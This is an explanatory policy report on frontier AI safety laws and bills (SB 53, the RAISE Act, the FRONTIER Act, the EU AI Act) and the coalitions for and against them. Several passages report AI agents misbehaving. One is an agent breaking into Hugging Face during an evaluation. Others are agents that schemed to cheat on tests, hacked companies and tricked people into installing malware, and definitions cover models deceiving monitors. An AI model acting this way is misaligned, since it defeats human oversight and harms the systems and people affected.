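# Who supports and who opposes combined AI safety laws: compute thresholds, incident reporting and audits

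## What the packages contain, and what makes a coalition cross-cutting

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on the companies that train the largest and most capable AI models. Recent ones usually combine several provisions: a size threshold that determines which companies the law covers, a safety plan that each company must publish, reports to an authority when something goes wrong and, in some texts, an outside audit. A package is a law or bill that combines provisions in this way. Packages make up a small part of AI legislation. MultiState, a firm that tracks bills in US states, counted 1,102 AI-related bills in the 2025 sessions, of which only about a dozen, in nine states, were AI safety bills.

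American politics is polarised, so party is the natural first guess for how these packages divide people. They could also divide rival companies or split both parties internally, because the duties fall on a handful of companies and a person who welcomes one duty may object strongly to another.

An imaginary developer called Alder can illustrate the duties. It has just trained a model using 2 × 10^26 computing operations, earns $600 million a year, and has spent $4 billion on AI development over the past three years.

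### Whom the threshold covers

The usual first test is a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a model or its developer falls under the law. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) define training compute as the total number of operations a computer performs during training. The common abbreviation, FLOPs, is easily mistaken for a measure of speed. They calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 10^26 operations, the most common US threshold, would take about 10,000 of these chips a year.

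Compute is a practical basis for legal thresholds because a company can estimate it before training starts, outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. It is less closely linked to danger, since some large models may pose little risk and some small ones a lot, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using the threshold only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Tests of what those models can do should then guide the choice of safeguards.

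Many US packages add a financial threshold. Under California's SB 53, every developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a basic report on its models, and heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. Alder meets both thresholds, but if its revenue were $300 million, it would be exempt from the heavier duties however much it spent on training.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that members of both parties introduced in July 2026, would close that gap by counting spending. It defines a "large frontier developer" as one that has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development within 36 months. A developer is "very large" if it has taken in more than $5 billion and spent more than $10 billion over the same period. Alder qualifies as large but not very large.

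The FRONTIER Act also counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold, so a model can cross it after the first training run has ended. Heim and Koessler had advised against counting this later compute, partly because many developers may fine-tune the same model and re-measuring it each time would be impractical.

The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold for its heaviest duties at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US figure, and its AI Office can also designate smaller models individually. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models were above 10^26 operations and about fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26. These outside estimates may well be too low, but they give a rough idea of how many more models a threshold ten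 times lower covers. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, even though more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it.

### What a safety plan must state

The safety plan, which the statutes call a "framework" or "protocol", is a company's own account of how it will handle catastrophic risk. US packages define that risk narrowly. In the FRONTIER Act it means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes property damage of over $1 billion. The harm must also happen in one of a few ways: the model helps someone make or release a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. SB 53 uses the same two figures. Neither law covers a hiring tool that discriminates against older applicants, though the tool may break other laws.

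Alder's plan must state the capability levels at which Alder would treat a model as dangerous, how it tests for them, and what it does when a model reaches one. One such level might be the point where a model gives an untrained person real help in producing a pathogen. The plan must also explain how test results affect the decision to release a model or use it inside the company. It must describe how Alder protects the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could run elsewhere) and how it makes sure internally that its staff carry out the plan.

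Alder picks the danger levels itself. The FRONTIER Act would limit that freedom somewhat, since a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for the plans. Even without those minimums, the bill would require developers to comply with the plans they publish. Breaking a promise that Alder could once have dropped quietly would carry a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation and each day.

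Alder reviews the plan every year and, if it changes the plan significantly, publishes its reasons within 30 days. It publishes a transparency report for each new model, including the results of its risk assessments, no later than the day of release. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why. About every three months, it sends the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

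### What counts as an incident, and by when

The FRONTIER Act defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, so an intruder copying the weights of Alder's model would qualify even if nobody was harmed. The others are loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model's use of deception to get round its developer's monitoring. Deception counts only if it shows materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

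Alder has 72 hours from when it has grounds for a reasonable belief, so its deadline is Thursday at nine. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Alder would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

Deadlines elsewhere vary. According to CSIS's comparison, New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit, while SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 typically allow 15 days. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which spells out how companies can meet the AI Act's duties, has deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for lesser harms. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as Alder's.

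How a bill defines an incident can matter more than its reporting deadline. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a second House bill, which would cover only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The breach began during an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model, so the bill as worded might not have covered it.

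### What an auditor checks, and who pays

The FRONTIER Act requires Alder to hire an outside firm each year to audit whether it has kept to its plan. The auditors are allowed access to unredacted documents, internal systems and staff. If the plan committed Alder to running the pathogen test before every release, and Alder skipped it for one hurried update, the auditors would record a material deviation, along with Alder's explanation and their own advice. Alder would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

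Alder pays for all this. The bill bars Alder from tying the auditor's payment to the result, and neither may hold a financial interest in the other. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has some reason to be lenient, which is a familiar problem in financial auditing.

An audit of this kind can miss a weak plan. If the pathogen test in Alder's plan were so easy that any model would pass it, Alder could follow the plan exactly and receive a clean report. The FRONTIER Act therefore adds a second check for the very large developers. A federally licensed "independent verification organization" would judge whether the plan and the safeguards are adequate, and would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary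 of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or release. Alder takes in $600 million a year, or $1.8 billion over three years, so it would be subject to this second check only once its revenue had nearly tripled and its spending had grown two and a half times.

State law requires less. Illinois will require annual compliance audits from 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). SB 53 and the final RAISE Act require a developer only to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator.

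### The main laws and bills

The table draws mostly on CSIS's comparison and, for the FRONTIER Act, on the July 2026 text. "Yes" means the component is present, whatever its strength.

| Law or bill | Size threshold | Published safety plan | Incident reporting | Independent audit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Governor's veto, September 2024 |
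| SB 53 (California) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | In effect since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Law, signed December 2025 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Law |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bill in committee, under revision |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Through the voluntary code | Yes | Through the voluntary code, with exceptions | Law since 2024 |

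The start date for SB 53 comes from a law firm's summary, Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The entry for the FRONTIER Act is the least settled. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, outlined changes on 19 November 2026, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still to come.

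The table's columns show where disagreement is likely. Every text includes a threshold, incident reporting and a safety plan, though in Europe the plan comes only through a voluntary code. Only some of the texts include audits. A count of who "supports AI safety laws" would therefore group together people who want quite different things.

### Coalitions around a new issue

Policy scholars call the groups that form around such laws advocacy coalitions. An advocacy coalition is a set of actors who both share beliefs about a policy problem and coordinate their efforts on it. They may be legislators, officials, companies, campaigners or researchers. The term comes from the advocacy coalition framework, which goes back to the political scientist Paul Sabatier's work in the 1980s. If two organisations that have never spoken send a committee similar letters, they share a position, but a jointly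 drafted amendment would be stronger evidence of a coalition because it also shows coordination.

Coalitions are less stable on new issues than on old ones, where everyone knows who their allies are and what the dispute is about. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, describes early AI policy in the US states as a field with no agreed definition of the problem, no obvious legislative committee to handle it, and no signals from party leaders about which side to take. Some actors had not yet worked out what they wanted. Unexpected alliances form easily under those conditions, but they can break up once the members discover what they disagree about.

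Jacobson and her colleagues propose four triggers that can turn such an issue partisan. The first is the definition of the problem: lawmakers may treat the same bill as a defence against biological weapons or as one more regulation of business. The second is the policy tool, since a duty to publish a document requires less state involvement than a power to stop a product. The third is the choice of participants. Academics tend to be credible to both parties, while civil rights groups or technology executives may make one of them wary. The fourth is the policy area the issue becomes attached to. An AI bill introduced as part of criminal justice reform, for example, gets drawn into existing disputes over criminal justice. Skilled advocates therefore steer a bill towards the least contentious area available, a practice the three political scientists call "subsystem shopping".

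Their evidence comes from a survey of 129 state legislators' offices in late 2021 and early 2022 and from case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support in both parties at first, but opportunities narrowed as lobbying became better organised and the proposed tools more forceful. The survey had a response rate of about 2 per cent, and the case studies covered only bills that passed, which tends to make agreement look more common than it was. The laws also covered particular uses of AI and predated the packages by years. The study therefore gives good reason to expect coalitions around the packages to shift, but it doesn't establish in which direction.

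A cross-cutting coalition has members from both parties, or from interests that usually oppose each other, and faces opponents from those same parties or interests. BillTrack50, a legislative database, lists six sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, three from each party, which meets the first condition. The coalition cuts across the parties only if the bill's opponents also come from both. If they all came from one party, the sponsors from that party would look more like defectors.

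### Party difference and its limits

For votes in a legislature there is a simple measure. Party difference is the gap between the share of Democrats who vote yes and the share of Republicans who do:

party difference = | (Democratic yes votes ÷ Democrats voting) − (Republican yes votes ÷ Republicans voting) |

It runs from 0, where the parties vote yes at the same rate, to 1, where everyone in one party votes yes and everyone in the other votes no.

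In a hypothetical chamber of 40 Democrats and 20 Republicans, 30 Democrats and 12 Republicans vote for one bill. The shares in favour are 0.75 and 0.60, a party difference of 0.15. On another bill, 38 Democrats and 2 Republicans vote in favour, so the shares are 0.95 and 0.10 and the difference is 0.85. The bills pass with 42 and 40 of the 60 votes, so the totals alone would hide the contrast. Both parties split substantially on the first bill, which is how a cross-cutting coalition appears in a roll call, while the second vote follows party lines with few exceptions.

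The measure works poorly when almost everyone agrees. If all 40 Democrats and 18 of the 20 Republicans vote yes, the difference is 0.10, lower than in the cross-cutting case, even though both opponents are Republicans. If all 60 members vote yes, the difference is 0, but there is no opposing side. A low figure is informative only when a fair number of members voted no.

Abstentions cause a different problem. Suppose all 40 Democrats vote yes, 10 Republicans vote yes, and the other 10 Republicans leave the room. The difference between the parties is 0 among those who voted, but 0.5 among all members. The more accurate figure depends on why the ten left, which roll calls don't record. They may have had another meeting, or they may have disliked the bill but preferred not to vote against it in public. One committee vote on SB 53, listed in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025),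 has 13 members in favour, none against and two not voting, and the list alone doesn't show what those two thought of the bill.

A bill's sponsors and its votes can suggest different levels of cross-party support. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) labels that same bill "partisan" because both listed sponsors are Democrats. A bill can start in one party and win votes from the other, or have sponsors from both and still divide the chamber. Sponsorship indicates who was willing to put their name to a text early on, which is separate from how members later vote. Companies and campaign groups have no vote, so their positions have to come from letters, testimony and consultation responses.

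Some bills never reach a full vote. In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, proposed a package with a threshold of 10^26 operations and requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the Republican White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. The committee vote gives a party difference of 0, but the main dispute was between Republicans and no roll call recorded it.

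## Supporters of disclosure and audits under one national law

One group of supporters accepts disclosure, incident reporting and outside audits for the largest developers, and wants Congress to put those duties into a single national law. Its best-known members are Anthropic and OpenAI, which the law would regulate. The group also includes the six House sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and, with varying reservations, several research and campaign organizations concerned with catastrophic risk.

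### The argument for a single law

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), notes that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing the risks of their models. He wants to replace this arrangement with public standards, independent verification and disclosure, with duties that cover only the handful of well-funded laboratories at the frontier. He argues that AI is already speeding up parts of AI research and that voluntary commitments are no longer enough.

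He prefers a federal law to state laws because outside assessors see highly sensitive material, and Congress could set one standard for their qualifications and security. If Alder, the imaginary developer, had to open its unreleased model to different auditors in each state, each additional group would increase the risk of a leak. State laws also set different deadlines for incident reports, though this is a smaller problem.

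This cost is easy to overstate, because companies gain less from replacing state laws as those laws become more alike. Lehane himself encourages the states to adopt common safeguards, which Congress could later write into federal law, a sequence he calls "reverse federalism".

A national law would also bind a company's competitors. Suppose Alder holds back a model for six weeks to repeat its pathogen test, while a competitor skips the test and takes Alder's customers. A voluntary pledge puts the company that keeps it at a disadvantage, but a law would impose the same delay on both. OpenAI wants the requirements to apply to its competitors as well as itself, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

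Lehane also argues that a technical lead will matter little if people and governments don't trust AI enough to adopt it. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to offer shares to the public when Lehane wrote. Settled rules probably make a company easier for investors to value.

### The sponsors and the organisations that praised the bill

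The House sponsors gave their reasons in a joint press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte, a California Republican, wants clear rules for developers. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also stresses a single national standard. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, likes that the bill leaves startups alone. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, argues that when an AI system breaks out of its developer's testing environment, the incident shouldn't be kept secret. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, objects to a "fifty-state patchwork", and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, calls the bill an imperfect first step that could pass.

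These reasons don't divide neatly by party. A Republican argues for disclosing accidents, and a Democrat raises the concern about differing state laws that technology companies usually raise. The partnership has since weakened. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan may advance a revised bill without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes.

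Five days after the bill was introduced, Rep. Lori Trahan's office published *What They're Saying*, a collection of ten favourable statements from nine organisations.

| Type | Organisation | Reservation in its statement |
|---|---|---|
| Think tanks and research institutes | Institute for Law & AI | Some flaws remain, and passage will be hard |
| | Carnegie Endowment (one fellow) | None |
| | Foundation for American Innovation | None |
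| | Canary Institute for AI Policy | None |
| Advocacy groups | Encode AI | Some important issues remain |
| | Secure AI Now | The bill is not perfect |
| | Alliance for a Better Future | None |
| Groups focused on auditing and verification | AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), two statements | State laws should stand until federal replacements are ready, and some audit provisions need clarifying |
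| | Fathom | None |

A sponsor's press office chose these quotations, so the list doesn't show how many groups disliked the bill. Some of the speakers are individual researchers, who don't necessarily speak for their employers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but also mentioned flaws he would like fixed. The two verification groups have a more direct interest in the bill than the rest, since compulsory audits would create demand for the kind of work they promote.

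The safety groups' reasons differ from the companies'. Anton Leicht, the Carnegie fellow, values outside evaluation because he thinks it would quickly build government capacity and show officials how laboratories use their models internally. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation likes that the bill regulates lightly, and he expects independent verifiers to adapt faster than fixed rules.

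No AI developer or trade association appears on the list. TechNet, a network of technology executives, responded to the bill by calling for a federal framework and describing the sponsors' June draft as "a constructive starting point", but stopped short of endorsing the July text. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the civil society group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticised the bill for displacing state safeguards and giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

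Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft because the preemption clause was too broad. According to *ICYMI*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the sponsors narrowed the clause to the catastrophic risks that the federal rules address, and the group then backed the bill as the best proposal so far. Sponsors and critics who negotiate over a text in this way come close to an advocacy coalition in the strict sense, whose members coordinate as well as share beliefs.

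The evidence mostly shows agreement between the companies and the safety groups. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told a conference in September 2026 that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing. He thought this part of the debate could move quickly (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Liccardo was describing agreement on these components, which does not establish that both sides would accept the same bill.

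### How OpenAI's position changed

OpenAI had accepted binding duties before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (OpenAI, June 2026) proposed a national framework based on the state laws and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. The blueprint included annual third-party audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

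The blueprint also included a compulsory test by CAISI before release. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, noted in its clause-by-clause review that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Those limits fit the position of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was in Washington that same week to urge lawmakers not to require companies to get government approval before releasing a model, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026).

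After the Hugging Face breach, Altman went further and publicly supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). However, PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* reported that he had discussed no specific proposals with lawmakers and had not committed to mandatory vetting of frontier models.

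Lehane's September essay called for mandatory national rules, and six days later he backed the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as OpenAI's first support for a federal audit mandate. The June blueprint had already recommended one, but OpenAI was now supporting one in a bill that others had written, though it supported only "parts of" that bill.

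Lehane says OpenAI now supports some state bills it previously declined to endorse, and he attributes the change to a recent jump in capabilities. Semafor attributes Altman's shift to the rogue agents. The timing fits both explanations. OpenAI's position on preemption has changed less. Its policy agenda supports displacing state laws on the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework exists.

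### How Anthropic's position changed

Anthropic has asked for a national standard for longer, and has become more specific about what it should contain. In October 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a uniform federal approach preferable to a patchwork of state laws in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Anthropic had earlier opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws because the ban offered no federal alternative. By June 2026 Amodei was writing that it was time "to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation" (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

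The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly research budget above $1 billion. Its compute threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, but it would allow 15 days for incident reports, compared with 72 hours under that bill.

Under Anthropic's proposal, outside evaluators would check compliance and also make their own assessment of the danger. They would read the unredacted risk report, question the company and publish a review saying where they disagreed. To stop companies from choosing a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggested that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. OpenAI also supports audits, but its proposed annual audits would test whether a developer had complied with its safety requirements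 rather than assess the danger.

In June Anthropic also said Congress should preempt state law only if the federal regime was at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Four months later it was circulating its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft that would require testing, transparency and independent evaluation, but would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge for the order. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

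Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* said this contradicted the June position. Strictly, it doesn't, because Anthropic had accepted preemption under a strong enough federal law and had listed court orders as one possible check on the agency's power. But the draft may not be strong enough by Anthropic's own June test, since several of the June options would have let an agency act when a developer had skipped a required evaluation, without waiting for an imminent catastrophe.

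### The capture objection

Critics suspect that companies ask for rules they expect to benefit from. This could be regulatory capture, in which regulated firms use their position to shape rules in their own favour. Large developers might welcome expensive duties that smaller rivals can't afford, or back a weak law to prevent a stronger one.

Gogia, an analyst, made the first argument about OpenAI's blueprint in a trade article that longform.social reposted. He said that the largest developers help define the thresholds and audit templates that everyone else inherits, and that such governance "can become a moat dressed as maturity". Companies do help write the rules. Amodei acknowledges, for example, that Anthropic proposed an early version of the revenue exemption in SB 53.

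That exemption is also the main reply. A startup far below the threshold pays nothing, and Amodei adds that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. This reply is convincing for small firms but less so for a company that has just crossed the threshold and must pay for its first audit out of $500 million in revenue, while its largest competitors spread the same cost over many billions. Stricter duties for the very largest developers, as in the FRONTIER Act, reduce that disadvantage.

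High thresholds do not address the worry that the law will be too weak. CSIS found that the state proposals that became law were modest and resembled existing industry practice, while the most demanding ones failed. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that OpenAI's blueprint specified preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods and assessor institutions its safety duties depend on. If Congress enacted preemption first, state law could disappear before the federal system worked. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) read Anthropic's October draft as a victory of business interests over safety concerns and argued that it could forestall stronger regulation.

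Supporters can answer that safety groups, which have no models to sell, also want disclosure and audits. These groups don't simply follow the companies. Bullock, for example, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The groups' support is good evidence that the duties have merits apart from any commercial advantage. It doesn't rule out regulatory capture in the details, such as who chooses the evaluator or what evidence justifies suspending a model. A few words in those provisions can matter a great deal to a developer.

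### What public comments reveal about industry influence

Companies could also capture a regulator through information, because they know more about their models than it does and might overwhelm it with technical material that others can't match. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 40 AI-related dockets from ten federal agencies. Dockets are the public files in which agencies collect comments on proposed rules or requests for information. Each of the 40 had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

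The researchers gathered 13,698 comments and removed very short ones, duplicates from mass campaigns and files without usable text, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and tested its accuracy against 101 documents they had annotated by hand. They then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length because longer comments cite more sources.

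Businesses cited about four sources in a comment of typical length. In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times (about nine), government bodies 2.2 times, and trade associations and coalitions 1.7 times. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses did. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited at about eight times the business rate.

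These figures count against the idea that businesses overwhelm regulators with references in public comments. But they measure only citations, so a company that described its own test results without citing a source would score low. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, and Tran and colleagues suggest that firms may leave legal citations to the associations that represent them. They also suggest that industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking" may be a delaying tactic, though citation counts can't show motive.

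The counts also don't measure who influenced the rules. Tran and colleagues recorded what commenters supplied, but did not code which policies they favoured or trace their requests into final decisions. Agencies can cite a comment without following its advice. In an earlier study of 854 federal rules, which Tran and colleagues review, about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments accompanied no change to the binding text. Other research they review found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules, so a thinly sourced letter from a powerful company may still influence a rule more than a well-referenced one from a university.

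The 40 dockets also don't cover Congress, where the sponsors are negotiating the FRONTIER Act and companies have other ways to reach members. Anthropic spent $2.1 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.5 million, a record for each, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. The subjects OpenAI lobbied on included cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and oversight of AI safety.

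## Supporters of binding government standards that states may exceed

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders John Thune (Republican) and Chuck Schumer (Democrat). The signatories argued that transparency is not enough without binding rules, and that AI companies should not write those rules.

### Three demands to the Senate

Signatories to the letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) demand that government set mandatory, enforceable safety standards for advanced AI. They want independent evaluators to examine the models and how companies develop them, and no developer to be able to decline an audit. They also want federal law to be a floor, so that states may add stricter rules. They call these demands the minimum they would expect from a federal framework.

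Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) had reported a day earlier that Thune, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a binding "duty of care" for AI developers. Under the proposal, the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. The senators were also considering a ban on states enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, which would conflict with the demand for a federal minimum that states may exceed.

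Supporters of government standards argue that a company can comply with a disclosure law and still release a dangerous model. Suppose Alder's plan promises extra safeguards only once a model can guide an untrained person through every step of making a pathogen, and its new model can do so for nearly every step. Alder can publish that result and release the model without them, and it will have kept its promise. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), more than 130 signatories made this objection to the June draft by the FRONTIER Act's sponsors. They thought the draft's audit and transparency provisions were worthwhile, but objected that it would not have required any company "to actually make its product safe".

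The three demands also depend on one another. If Alder writes the standard, an auditor can confirm only that Alder followed it. If government writes the standard but nobody outside the company checks, the public has to take Alder's word for its test results. If Congress sets a weak standard and overrides stronger state laws, people in those states lose protection.

The signatories cited as evidence the summer's incidents with AI agents, whistleblowers' accounts, and companies' incomplete disclosure of loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. Anthropic had just promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and competitors had said they would do the same. The signatories welcomed these promises but pointed out that when access is voluntary, the company decides how much to allow.

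This evidence is a stronger argument for outside access than for any particular standard. The incidents show that developers failed to contain their agents, but not that a government agency knows which rule would have prevented those failures. The letter specifies no agency, test or acceptable level of risk, so a "standard" could mean anything from a compulsory pathogen test to a licence. Samuel Hammond's view that independent verifiers can adapt faster than fixed rules is therefore still a serious objection. Government could answer part of it by setting the result that developers must achieve and letting them choose the method.

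### Who signed

The table sorts the signatories by their main concern.

| Main concern | Organisations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (8 organisations) | Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, FAR.AI, Future of Life Institute, Humans in Control, Secure AI Project | Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project), Alexander Turner (AI researcher), Alex Bores (New York state legislator), Girish Sastry (Guidelight), Malo Bourgon (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) |
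| Consumers and democracy (9) | Common Cause, CommonDefense.us, Consumer Reports, Demand Progress Action, Economic Security Project Action, Issue One, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, Tech Oversight Project | None |
| Child safety (2) | Common Sense Media, Design It For Us | None |
| Conservative family policy (1) | Institute for Family Studies | None |

Some placements are debatable. For example, Americans for Responsible Innovation also campaigns on harm to children, and the Tech Oversight Project could count as a child-safety group.

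The count shows that organisations with different concerns coordinated enough to accept the same text. It doesn't show how many people they represent, how much each cares about each demand, or who declined to sign. It also doesn't predict their views on a particular bill. For example, Encode AI praised the FRONTIER Act in July and Public Knowledge came to support it, while Americans for Responsible Innovation demanded critical changes.

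### Different reasons for the same rules

The catastrophic-risk groups fear losing control of the technology. Bores, a Democrat, made this argument two weeks earlier with other state legislators in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). They pointed to reports of agents that had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. The legislators argued that such behaviour threatens much of society's digital infrastructure if researchers can't reliably prevent it. A rule that applies only after release would come too late for this danger, because a model can escape control while its developer is still testing it.

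Consumer and democracy groups worry more about corporate power, which would be a problem even if every model did what its developer wanted. The signatories of the June letter describe a state attorney general with a small budget who faces years of litigation against "the richest companies on earth". If a federal law displaced state rules on AI development, companies could argue that almost any state AI law was such a rule. Even if they lost in court, the cost of litigation could deter states from enforcing their laws.

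Child-safety groups draw on their experience with social media. In February 2026, thirty organisations, many founded by or for parents, wrote to the Senate in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. Nearly thirty years earlier, Congress had passed Section 230, which shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. The groups said the law had left families without recourse, and that broad preemption of state AI laws would repeat the mistake on a larger scale. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) later listed laws that preemption might threaten, including a Massachusetts law against deepfake pornography and state codes requiring safer design for children.

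### The conservative case

Some conservatives defend state AI regulation on federalist grounds. The Washington Examiner's *Federalism doesn't end with artificial intelligence* opposed a proposed ten-year ban on such regulation in the name of "federalism, local control, and limited government". Discussing the same proposal, The Blaze's *The One Big Beautiful Bill Act hides a big, ugly AI betrayal* warned of elected local leaders "stripped of the power to regulate the most powerful technology ever invented". Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who led the fight against the ban, said it could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*.

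Other conservatives disagree, including Vice President JD Vance, who has argued that federal preemption is necessary to stop progressive states from controlling AI's future. The Institute for Family Studies answered in *On AI, Trump Should Support Red States* (2026) that the White House's first major target had been Utah, a reliably Republican state, and not California or Colorado. It also called the president's authority to block state laws on his own "dubious at best". In *The White House Is Wrong. Utah Voters Want Safe AI*, the institute complained that the White House "abruptly reneged on its compromise with red state lawmakers".

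Federalism explains why a conservative would want states to keep their powers, but the conservative argument for federal standards is based on national security. In May 2026, more than 60 allies of President Trump asked him to require testing and government approval of the most powerful models before release. In a letter organised by Humans First, a conservative group, they compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation. According to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026), they objected to "allowing unelected elites to experiment on the public without safeguards or accountability". Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who signed the letter, told Axios that "we must have mandatory testing and government approval". The Republican senator Josh Hawley has sponsored a bill with a Democrat that would also compel testing.

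Three people who signed this letter work for organisations that signed in September. They are Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. Axios describes Steinhauser as a conservative activist. The September alliance therefore has closer links to conservatives than the table's single family organisation suggests.

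### Where civil rights and labour groups part from the others

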